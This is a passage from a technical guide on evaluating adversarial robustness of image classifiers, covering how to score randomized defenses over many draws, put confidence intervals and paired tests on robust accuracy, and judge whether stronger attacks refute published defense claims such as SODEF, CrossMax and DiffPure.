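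Checking every attack step with 150 draws would have taken too much computation, so the evaluators used a two-stage check. At each step, the attack averaged 15 draws to compute its gradient, and the same draws gave a provisional label. If that label was wrong, the evaluators averaged 150 more draws and counted the attack as successful only if the new label was also wrong. They also used the 150-draw label to identify images the defense misclassified before the attack, and counted those as failures. This is safer than relying on one draw, but it suits only an evaluation of the averaged classifier. An image that classifier gets wrong may still get the right label on 40% of single draws, and an attack could lower that percentage further.

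The two-stage check greatly reduces selection error but doesn't eliminate it, because the attack still stops at the first confirmed break. For example, if a two-class defense labels an altered image correctly on 60% of draws, a large enough vote would almost always be right. But a 15-draw majority is wrong 21% of the time, and over 50 steps it is almost certain to be wrong at least once. A 151-draw majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. The chance that both majorities are wrong at the same step at least once is about 7% over 50 steps and about 30% over five restarts. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that some of the breaks they saw late in long attacks were probably leftover randomness. In this example, one more test on 151 fresh draws would label the image correctly more than 99% of the time.

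This may also be why 50 draws were enough for Du and colleagues, who found that number a practical compromise on CIFAR-10. They re-score each image once, after the attack, so a borderline image has one chance to fail by luck rather than hundreds.

The argument does not apply to a system that makes a single draw per image, for which the evaluator should report single-draw accuracy.

### What re-scoring changed

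Du and colleagues measured how much the number of draws affects the stability of a result. They ran three trials against DiffPure on the same 60 images and scored each with 1, 30 and 50 draws per image.

| Draws per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 points |

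Each image accounts for 1.67 points, so with 50 draws the three trials differed by only one or two images. Three trials give only a rough estimate of the spread, but it shrank with more draws, as theory predicts. With one draw per image, an evaluator who ran only the first trial would have reported a figure ten points lower than one who ran only the third.

They then reran DiffAttack and re-scored its images. Kang and colleagues had reported that the attack left DiffPure with 46.88% accuracy, but re-scoring gave 55.49% with one draw per image and 61.57% with 50. For a second defense, which uses a different type of diffusion model, the reported accuracy was 54.69%, and re-scoring gave 64.70% with one draw and 67.65% with 50.

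Du and colleagues attribute such differences to how evaluators handle randomness, and warn that counting the first wrong label as a success exaggerates an attack's strength. But randomness may not be the only cause. Kang and colleagues used 512 images, and Du and colleagues used a different random sample of 510. Two samples of that size would rarely differ by almost nine points through luck alone, but Du and colleagues also say they fixed problems in earlier attack code, and their rerun may have differed in other ways. They were also promoting a rival attack. A better test would compare the success rate recorded during the attack with the rate on fresh randomness, using the same saved images.

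When both attacks were scored in the same way, Du and colleagues' attack left DiffPure with accuracy ten points lower than DiffAttack did on one draw, and 19 points lower on 50 draws. Comparing the new attack's one-draw figure of 45.69% with DiffAttack's published 46.88% would have suggested that it was hardly an improvement.

### Why combining draws can raise or lower the score

Increasing the number of draws from one to 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy by six points under DiffAttack but lowered it from 45.69% to 42.75% under Du and colleagues' attack. Du and colleagues averaged the draws, which reduces noise but also changes the quantity being measured. They explain that more draws reinforce each image's majority answer, whether right or wrong.

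In this example, two attacks on a two-class defense are each tested on 100 images, and p is the probability that the defense classifies an attacked image correctly on a single random draw. After the stronger attack, 60 images have p = 0.3 and 40 have p = 0.7. Single-draw accuracy is 46%, but a majority vote over many draws gets only the 40 images with p = 0.7 right, so accuracy falls to 40%. After the weaker attack, 22 images have p = 0.3 and 78 have p = 0.8. Single-draw accuracy is 69%, and the vote raises it to 78%.

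Du and colleagues saw a similar rise when they attacked DiffPure under a limit on the combined size of all the changes to a picture instead of on the largest change. Accuracy was 70.00% with one draw and 77.65% with 50. Under the same limit, the accuracy of their energy-based defense barely changed, from 41.96% to 41.76%, presumably because the gains and losses canceled out.

Combining draws usually raises clean accuracy, because most draws get most unaltered images right. In the tests with the usual limit, DiffPure's clean accuracy rose from 89.00% with one draw to 93.33% with 50. Du and colleagues' attack therefore lowered accuracy by 43 points with one draw and by 51 points with 50 draws.

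### Attackers who profit from lucky draws

If an attacker can resubmit an image, a lucky random draw gets it through just as well as a good alteration does. Lucas and colleagues base their case against randomized defenses on this kind of attacker. This objection to scoring on fresh randomness is correct, but it concerns k-attempt robust accuracy, which the evaluator should report under that name, along with k and the clean accuracy over the same number of attempts.

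The first wrong label in a white-box attack is a poor measure of k-attempt accuracy. The attack usually runs on the attacker's own copy of the defense, and an input that succeeds there through a lucky draw may not fool the deployed system, which will draw new random numbers. The number of attempts is also unclear, since it depends on the steps and restarts and on when the attack stopped. Most of those attempts use unfinished alterations, whereas a persistent attacker would submit the best one every time. If the attack queries the deployed system, each query counts as an attempt toward k.

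The labels from re-scoring give a better estimate. Raising c/m to the power k seems natural but overstates the defense's accuracy on average when k is above 1. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k recorded draws that contain no error:

$$\hat R_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

For an image with 45 correct labels in 50 draws, the simple method gives a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts, and the unbiased one gives 31%. The unbiased formula needs at least k draws per image, so an evaluator reporting accuracy over 100 attempts has to record at least 100 labels for each saved image.

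## Put a confidence interval on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of test images is an estimate of the accuracy that the same attack would leave on an unlimited supply of similar images. A second evaluator who ran the attack on other images, with other random numbers, would get a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated evaluations.

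### Where the variation comes from

Some images are easier to attack than others, and a sample of 100 may by chance contain too many easy ones. The defense's random draws add more variation. The attack also uses random numbers, so running it again produces a different altered image with a different p. Training is random too, so two networks trained with the same code will differ somewhat in robust accuracy.

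Testing on more images reduces the variation from the images, the draws and the attack, provided the attack uses separate random numbers for each image, but it does not reduce the variation from training, because every image goes through the same trained network. Suppose robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. An evaluator who tests one network on 10,000 images can measure that network's robust accuracy to within about one point, but the training method's average only to within about 2.2 points. Measuring that average more precisely requires training more networks.

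A confidence interval computed on one network applies only to that network. Zhang and colleagues trained their own copy of the CrossMax defense from its public code, because the designers had not released the larger models behind their best results. Their interval therefore doesn't account for differences between their copy and those larger models.

### The variance of the estimate

As before, c is the number of correct labels in m fresh draws on one attacked image. For a given image, c/m has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m, like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Choosing the image at random adds the variation in p between images:

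$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{c_i}{m}\right)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}{m}.$$

The estimate averages n independently chosen images, which divides the variance by n:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_{\text{single}})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}{m}\right).$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

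With one draw per image, the two terms in the brackets add up to R(1 − R), where R is the average of p. The results then behave like n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R, no matter how p varies between images. Extra draws can lower the variance, but how much depends on the defense. The table gives the standard error for 100 images when R is 50%.

| Draws per image | Every p is 0 or 1 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Every p is 0.5 |
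|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | 5.0 points | 2.9 points | 0 |

If every p is 0 or 1, the defense always gives the same answer for a given image, so more draws add no information and only more images narrow the interval. If every image has the same p, a new draw narrows the interval as much as a new image does. Real defenses fall between these two cases.

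The standard deviation of the n scores c/m, divided by √n, includes both terms, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate them separately. Treating 100 images with 50 draws each as 5,000 independent results is a serious mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is correct only if every image has the same p. If every p is 0 or 1, the true standard error is seven times as large.

The same formula shows how to divide a computing budget between images and draws. If attacking one image costs A and scoring one draw costs b, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

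$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{A}{b}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}.$$

For example, suppose the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an attack takes as much computation as 4,000 scoring draws. The best choice is then about 89 draws per image. Compared with that choice, reaching the same precision takes only 15% more computation with ten draws per image, but almost three times as much with one.

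### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

When each image is scored once as right or wrong, the data are c correct images out of n. This holds for a deterministic defense and for a randomized one scored on one draw or one vote per image. The rough interval works badly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For two correct images in 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for none in 100 it has zero width.

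The Wilson interval fixes this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of R instead of from the estimate. It keeps every R for which

$$|\hat R-R|\ \le\ z\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Solving for R gives the two ends:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat R+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the value of R at which c or more images would be classified correctly with probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which c or fewer would be. The interval contains the true R at least 95% of the time, whatever its value, but is slightly wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true R about 95% of the time on average, though for some values of R the rate can be slightly below 95%.

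The last column below gives an upper limit for an attack that leaves no image correctly classified.

| Images | 10% correct, Wilson | 10% correct, Clopper–Pearson | 50% correct, Wilson | 50% correct, Clopper–Pearson | None correct, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.7–20.1% | 3.8–20.5% | 37.7–62.3% | 36.8–63.2% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 5.5–17.4% | 4.9–17.6% | 40.4–59.6% | 39.8–60.2% | 3.0% |
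| 512 | 7.7–12.9% | 7.5–12.9% | 45.7–54.3% | 45.6–54.4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.3–12.0% | 8.2–12.0% | 46.9–53.1% | 46.9–53.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 9.4–10.6% | 9.4–10.6% | 49.0–51.0% | 49.0–51.0% | 0.03% |

The number of images matters much more than the choice between the two methods. Evaluators who score several draws per image can also put their estimate into the Wilson formula with n set to the number of images. The resulting interval will be somewhat too wide, because extra draws can only reduce the variance.

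Zhang and colleagues' lowest result on CrossMax rounds to 11 correct images in 100. The Wilson interval for that count is 6.3% to 18.6%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 5.6% to 18.8%.

The robust accuracy claimed for a defense needs an interval too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.88% for the same defense on 128 images, which gives a Wilson interval of 64% to 79%. With adversarial training they reported 78.13%, which gives an interval of 70% to 84%. That interval includes the earlier record of 73.71%, so 128 images were too few to show an improvement over it.

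An evaluator can choose the sample size in advance. For an interval of ±h around an accuracy near R, the number of images is

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,R(1-R)}{h^2}.$$

When accuracy is near 50%, a confidence interval of ±5 points requires about 385 images, ±2 points about 2,400, and ±1 point about 9,600. Halving the width takes four times as many images. This is a problem for defenses that clean images with diffusion models, because attacks on them are slow. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) estimate that one such experiment would take almost ten days on a single A100 graphics processor. They used 512 images, so if the time grows in proportion, 2,400 images would take about 47 days.

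### Spread across runs

Lee and Kim report that DiffPure kept 46.84±1.44% accuracy under their attack. A reader could easily take that to mean that the true figure probably lies between 45.4% and 48.3%. However, the 1.44 is the standard deviation of five runs on one fixed subset of 512 images. The usual calculation for a single run on 512 images gives a much wider range:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4684\times0.5316}{512}}\approx0.043,$$

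or ±4.3 points.

The standard deviation estimates how much the result would vary across repeated evaluations on the same 512 images. The confidence interval estimates how far the result may be from the accuracy on all such images. If the subset contained images that were unusually easy to attack, all five runs would come out too low, and you couldn't detect this from how closely they agreed.

The published spread lets us separate the two kinds of variation. In squared percentage points, the total variance of a single run is about 4.86. The spread across runs accounts for 1.44², or 2.07, which leaves 2.79 for the choice of images. Averaging five runs reduces only the run-to-run part, so the variance of the mean is 2.79 + 2.07/5 = 3.20. The 95% interval for the published mean is therefore about ±3.5 points. This is approximate because five runs give only a rough estimate of the run-to-run standard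 deviation. By the standard formula, its true value could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.1 points.

Repeating the attack on the same images is an inefficient way to gain precision. A single run on 2,560 different images would have taken about as much compute as five runs on 512 images, and given an interval of ±1.9 points. Repeated runs are still useful for checking that the attack behaves consistently, but a few dozen images would be enough for that.

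Zhang and colleagues also reported each result as a mean and standard deviation over ten runs. Plain PGD left 54.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. At that accuracy, results from fresh samples of 100 images would typically have a standard deviation of about 5.0 points, so the runs almost certainly reused the same images. The 6% to 19% interval above treats their lowest result as a single count, but that result is a mean of ten runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The calculation used for DiffPure gives a narrower range of roughly 7% to 15%.

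A smaller correction applies if the goal is only to estimate a defense's score on the complete CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. Because the 512 images are about 5% of that set, the single-run interval shrinks from ±4.3 to ±4.2 points. A deterministic defense evaluated on all 10,000 images has no sampling error.

### When every result is the same

An attack that leaves none of n images correctly classified doesn't establish that accuracy is exactly 0% on all images. If the true accuracy were U, the chance of finding no correct image would be (1 − U)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit in the table:

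$$U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Likewise, an attack that fails on all 100 images could still succeed on as many as 3% of similar images.

It also applies to repeated draws on a single image. If a defense labels an attacked image correctly on 50 draws out of 50, its chance of error per draw could still be 5.8%. At that rate, it would label the image correctly on all of 100 submissions only 0.25% of the time. Fifty correct labels are therefore good evidence about single-draw accuracy but almost none about accuracy over 100 attempts.

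### The bootstrap over images

Some scores have no convenient interval formula. One example is k-attempt accuracy, which averages a different fraction for each image. The bootstrap estimates the variation by resampling the evaluator's own data:

1. Pick n images at random from the n test images, allowing repeats, and keep all m labels for each image together.
2. Calculate the score on this new sample.
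3. Repeat many times, then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the ends of the interval.

The resampling must treat each image as a unit. Pooling the labels from different images and resampling them individually repeats the mistake of treating the 5,000 results as independent. Resampling the images and then the draws within each image would count the noise in the draws twice.

In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to evaluate face-recognition systems. The attacks edit a photograph, for example by changing the person's apparent age or pose, so that the system no longer matches it to another photograph of the same person. An undefended network recognized 73 of 216 attacked pairs (33.8%), with a bootstrap interval of 27.8% to 40.3%. The Wilson interval is the same to one decimal place, so the bootstrap had no advantage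 here, although it does when images have fractional scores.

The bootstrap fails when every result is the same. Several of the undefended networks recognized all 156 unaltered pairs in a second dataset, and Shapira and colleagues report an interval of 100.0% to 100.0% for each. Every resample of 156 successes contains only successes, so the bootstrap cannot produce any other interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 97.7% to 100%.

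### Compare two attacks on the same images

Suppose attack A leaves 30 of 100 images correctly classified, and attack B leaves 22 of the same 100. The Wilson intervals are 22% to 40% and 15% to 31%, but their overlap doesn't show that the difference is due to chance. Both attacks were run on the same easy and hard images, so much of the variation affects both results equally.

McNemar's test removes that shared variation by using only the images on which the two attacks had different results.

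| | Still correct under B | Broken by B |
|---|---|---|
| **Still correct under A** | 20 | 10 |
| **Broken by A** | 2 | 68 |

The 88 images on the diagonal don't help to decide which attack is stronger. Of the other 12, B alone broke ten and A alone broke two. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 12 would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to two is

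$$2\cdot\frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}}{2^{12}}=\frac{158}{4096}\approx0.039.$$

This is fairly good evidence that B is stronger. The difference is eight points, with an approximate 95% interval of 1 to 15 points. But the same totals could have come from 36 disagreements, 22 in favor of B and 14 in favor of A. The probability would then be about 0.24, and the result would be inconclusive. Readers cannot distinguish these cases using only the two accuracy figures, so evaluators should publish the result for each image.

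The same method works for two defenses tested on the same images. On the smaller face dataset, an undefended network recognized 72.4% of attacked pairs at a moderate attack strength, and the version that Shapira and colleagues had trained to resist such edits recognized 81.4%. Because the intervals overlap, they conclude that the advantage falls short of full statistical separation. The difference is 14 pairs out of 156. If only one network was correct on 20 of the pairs, split 17 to 3 in favor of the trained network, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would be about 0.003. With 60 such pairs, split 37 to 23, it would be about 0.09. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is stricter than necessary and can miss a real improvement.

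For a randomized defense scored on many draws, the evaluator can subtract one attack's c/m from the other's on each image. The standard deviation of those n differences, divided by √n, is the standard error of the overall difference.

Spread across runs is also useful for comparing attacks, as long as the conclusion is limited to the images tested. Lee and Kim compared attackers who imitate the defense's own denoising method with attackers who use a different one. In one setting, the matching attack left 44.77±1.48% accuracy and the other left 46.68±1.25%. The difference is 1.9 points. With five runs each, its standard error is

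$$\sqrt{\frac{1.48^2+1.25^2}{5}}\approx0.87$$

points, so this comparison alone is borderline. All four of their comparisons favored the matching attack, and two of the differences were more than three standard errors, so the effect on these images is probably real.

### What papers report

AutoAttack set the reporting pattern that many later papers follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a single robust accuracy figure, without an interval, for each of 49 deterministic models. For randomized defenses, it gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs, using the whole test set for most models and 1,000 images for one especially slow defense.

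The table compares the published standard deviations with the 95% interval for a single run on the same number of images. A fair comparison requires roughly doubling the standard deviations.

| Source and accuracy | Images | Runs | Published standard deviation | 95% interval for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, 45.56% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.20 points | ±1.0 points |
| Croce and Hein, 9.92% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.03 points | ±0.6 points |
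| Croce and Hein, 26.3% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.85 points | ±2.7 points |
| Lee and Kim, 46.84% | 512 | 5 | 1.44 points | ±4.3 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 54.0% | 100 | 10 | 2.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 11.3% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 points | ±6.2 points |

In the second row, the difference is a factor of ten even after doubling. Croce and Hein found that the random numbers used by that defense had little influence on the result. Five runs therefore agree almost perfectly, while the choice of images still matters as much as it would for a deterministic network.

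Image-sampling error matters only if a comparison of two attacks is meant to extend beyond the images tested. AutoAttack left one deterministic model with 52.84% accuracy, while the model's designers had reported 52.81%. If both figures come from the full test set of 10,000 images, the designers' attack broke three more images. That count needs no interval, but it is very weak evidence about which attack would do better on new images. Croce and Hein warn that some of the published figures they compare against come from subsets. They also had to retrain some models, which adds training variation to the comparison.

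Other papers report less detail. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested a defense that adds its own small perturbation to each picture before classifying it. Their main results are means of three repeats, with the variances in an appendix. Three repeats are too few to estimate the spread well, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the calculated value.

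Shapira and colleagues' bootstrap intervals are more informative because they specify that the intervals cover uncertainty from the finite set of image pairs. Any report can do this in one line, such as "46.8% (95% interval 42.5–51.2%; 512 random test images, one run, one draw per image, one trained network)". If a figure after a ± sign is a standard deviation, the report should label it as one and include whether the runs used the same images.

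### A stronger attack can land below the interval

A confidence interval on robust accuracy covers sampling error for the attack that the evaluator ran, but not the possibility of a better attack. CrossMax's robust accuracy was 54% under plain PGD, with a Wilson interval of 44% to 63%, and 27.5% under the improved attack, with an interval of about 20% to 37%. The final 11% is well below both intervals. Testing PGD on a million images would have narrowed its interval, but that interval would still have applied only to PGD.

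Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the upper end of the interval also limits true robust accuracy. If the defense classifies 11 of 100 attacked images correctly, an evaluator can conclude with high confidence that its true robust accuracy is no more than about 19%. The lower end, 6%, applies only to accuracy against this attack, and true robust accuracy may be zero.

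### What certified smoothing adds

The certificates of randomized smoothing use some of the same statistics to support a much stronger statement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, start from p₁ and p₂, the true probabilities of the two most common labels among noisy copies of one image. With noise from a Laplace distribution of scale λ, they prove that the most probable label stays the same under any alteration whose pixel changes add up to no more than

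$$-\lambda\log(1-p_1+p_2).$$

Nobody knows p₁ and p₂ exactly, so Li and colleagues replace them with conservative estimates from one-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, using a lower bound for p₁ and an upper bound for p₂. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which splits the allowed 5% chance of error between the two intervals.

Suppose the network labels 90 of 100 noisy copies "cat" and ten "dog". Using 0.9 and 0.1 directly would give a distance of 1.61λ. The cautious values are 0.824 and 0.176, which reduce the guaranteed distance to 1.04λ. With 1,000 copies and the same proportions, the guaranteed distance is 1.42λ.

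In this calculation, the sample consists of noisy copies of one image, and the interval allows only for error in estimating p₁ and p₂. The guarantee can be wrong because of an unlucky sample of noise, but not because someone finds a better attack. Li and colleagues allow for unlucky samples by multiplying their certified accuracy by 0.95.

The share of test images with a certificate is still an estimate from n images, so it needs its own interval. If a certificate covers 200 of 500 images at some distance, the Wilson interval for that share is 36% to 44%. If an attack limited to the same distance leaves 300 of the 500 correctly classified, the interval for that share is 56% to 64%. Ignoring the small chance of a wrong certificate, the evaluator can conclude that true robust accuracy at that distance is between about 36% and 64%.

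## Decide whether a partial break refutes the claim

A paper that proposes a defense usually makes three claims. It reports a number, such as 60% robust accuracy. It credits that number to a mechanism, such as a cleaning step or a random mask. It also implies that the defense makes the network at least somewhat more robust. A partial break can refute one of these claims without refuting the others, so each should be judged separately.

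### Is the published number wrong, and by how much?

A published robust accuracy was too high if it lies above the confidence interval around the new measurement. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained adversarially with extra images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same network and measured 59.53% on the full test set. The interval around that measurement is 58.6% to 60.5%, so the published figure was too high. The CrossMax defense's accuracy of about 62% under AutoAttack was also too high, since a stronger attack reduced it to 11%.

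An interval can show that a number is wrong, but the evaluator also has to look at the size of the error. Carmon and colleagues' figure had to be corrected by three points, and their network was still the most robust of the 25 that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. CrossMax, by contrast, lost more than four fifths of its apparent robustness.

Croce and Hein's results suggest drawing the line between a correction and a collapse somewhere between six and 11 points of lost accuracy. Of the 25 networks, 16 ended up within six points of their published accuracy, and the other nine fell by more than 11. Three of those nine kept less than 0.3% accuracy, while six kept between 27% and 43%, which makes them partial breaks.

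AutoAttack's four attacks help explain the difference. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and one searches at random without gradients. The table compares Carmon and colleagues' network with one of the six partial breaks.

| Attack | Carmon and colleagues' network | Network with 68.7% published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD version, cross-entropy loss | 61.74% | 71.40% |
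| PGD version, alternative loss | 59.54% | 37.54% |
| Smallest alteration | 60.12% | 38.99% |
| Random search | 66.63% | 66.88% |
| Best result for each image | 59.53% | 36.45% |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within about two points of each other, so the original evaluators' attack worked but was slightly too weak. On the second, changing the loss function lowered accuracy by 34 points, so an attack that used only the usual cross-entropy loss would have mostly failed.

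A small correction can still refute a claim that one network is more robust than another. Two other networks in the comparison had reported robust accuracies of 58% and 57.4%. AutoAttack lowered these to 53.42% and 54.92%, which reverses the networks' order.

### Does the defense beat the same network without it?

Many defenses add something to an existing network, so an evaluator can attack the network with and without the addition. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* for nine defenses that run an optimization on every input before classifying it. Some try to clean the image, and others adjust the network. All the results are for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 except where noted.

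| Defense | Designers' figure | New figure | Network without the defense | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
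| Latent-distribution training with input repair | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control (limit 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The defenses in the first five rows were built on networks that were already robust, and none improved on its network. The underlying network accounts for all of the 52.2% accuracy that SODEF kept, so SODEF could look fairly strong to a reader who saw only that figure.

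SODEF passes the network's features through a layer governed by a differential equation, chosen so that small disturbances should die out. Its designers reported robust accuracy about four points above the underlying network's 53.69%. They evaluated it partly by running AutoAttack on the underlying network and testing the resulting images on SODEF. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network, so most of these images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 images, SODEF scored 60.9%. When they instead transferred the alterations with the highest loss, including those that had failed to fool the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

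The 1.7-point difference between SODEF and its underlying network amounts to 17 images. That would be significant in a paired test only if the two classifiers disagreed on fewer than about 75 images. But a larger version showed the same pattern, scoring 64.20% with SODEF and 66.56% without it. The designers had claimed 71.28% with SODEF. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) also reports that SODEF and the anti-adversary layer slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. The claimed improvement therefore has no remaining support, though it isn't certain that SODEF does harm.

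The design of the anti-adversary layer supports the same conclusion. The layer alters each picture to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts. This leaves the label unchanged, apart from rare numerical errors, so the layer cannot make a vulnerable picture safe. It can only disrupt attacks that use gradients or confidence scores. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with an attack that uses only the predicted label. Accuracy under that attack was 66.6% with or without the layer.

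### Does it beat adversarial training?

A defense can easily beat an undefended network, because PGD usually reduces such a network to about 0%. Adaptive denoising purification, which adds noise to the picture and cleans it with a generative model, is the clearest example in the table. Its robust accuracy of 33.7% is far above zero, but about ten points below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack. The two have about the same clean accuracy (86.9% and 87.14%). The purification defense also took 176 times the computation of its own undefended network, while the adversarially trained network needs only one pass per image.

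The comparison has to include clean accuracy because designers can often trade it for robustness. One of the six partially broken networks had 89.98% clean accuracy and 36.64% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network is more robust but has lower clean accuracy, so that comparison alone is not decisive. Carmon and colleagues' network is a much fairer match, with 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy, but the comparison is still unequal because that network was trained with additional data.

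The AID-purifier shows how a weak baseline can make a defense look better than it is. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. But Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% robust accuracy on SVHN with 86% clean accuracy, so the defense had started from an unusually poor network. A longer attack with more restarts then lowered its robust accuracy to 25.0%.

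The right baseline depends on the claim. A designer who claims the best result on CIFAR-10 has to beat the strongest published network, which by 2024 had reached 73.71% robust accuracy. One who claims an improvement that takes little compute should compare the defense with adversarial training on the same data and a network of the same size. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of alteration and lowers clean accuracy. A defense that does worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could still be useful where adversarial training is impractical, but its designers would need to test it there.

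### Does the credited component matter?

Some defenses combine a new component with adversarial training, and the adversarial training alone can make the result look good. The evaluator should retrain the network without the new component and attack both versions.

Athalye and colleagues made this comparison for thermometer encoding. They reduced the adversarially trained version to 30% accuracy, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust. The encoding's designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

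*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect with k-Winners-Take-All. The defense's designers had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy when it was combined with adversarial training, and the new attack reduced that to 0.16%.

Mixup Inference is a less extreme case. It blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's scores over the blends. Its designers measured about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, which attacked each picture several times and averaged the resulting alterations, though the individual attacks did not work well. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked through the whole blending process and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained network had 42.5% accuracy without blending, so blending adds at most 1.4 points, compared with the apparent gain of more than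 14 in the original evaluation. Even those 1.4 points are doubtful, because Tramèr and colleagues stopped after 50 steps to save computation and expected a longer attack to lower accuracy further.

### Was accuracy still falling when the attacker stopped?

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong labels, so that one alteration is less likely to fool them all. Its designers reported 48% accuracy with alterations limited to 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

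| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the different attack | 0% |

Running more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy further, so an evaluator who checked only the number of steps would have concluded that true robust accuracy was about 10%. The attack that found the last adversarial examples works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble misclassifies and moves toward the original while keeping the wrong label.

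Tramèr and colleagues had better grounds for stopping in another case. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses one detector for each class, trained to accept pictures of that class and reject altered pictures of the others. The new attack lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% on one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% on the other. Using 200 steps and ten random starts removed only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that nothing in the defense's simple design should obstruct gradients, and that their attack is simple enough to make coding errors unlikely. An attack on the detectors with no distance limit produces recognizable pictures of the target class, as it does with other robust networks. This is good evidence, but not proof, that 37% is close to the second version's true robust accuracy.

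### What a failed attack is worth

The evidence that an image is robust can be only as good as the attack that failed on it. Suppose a share R of images is truly robust, and the attack finds an adversarial example for a share s of the rest. The measured accuracy A consists of the robust images and the ones the attack missed:

$$A=R+(1-R)(1-s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=1-\frac{1-A}{s}.$$

If an attack leaves 40% accuracy, the true figure depends heavily on s.

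| Share of vulnerable images the attack breaks | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% |

In the Ensemble Diversity case, every image turned out to be vulnerable, but the designers' attack had found adversarial examples for only 52% of them. Nobody could have known this from the 48% robust accuracy alone.

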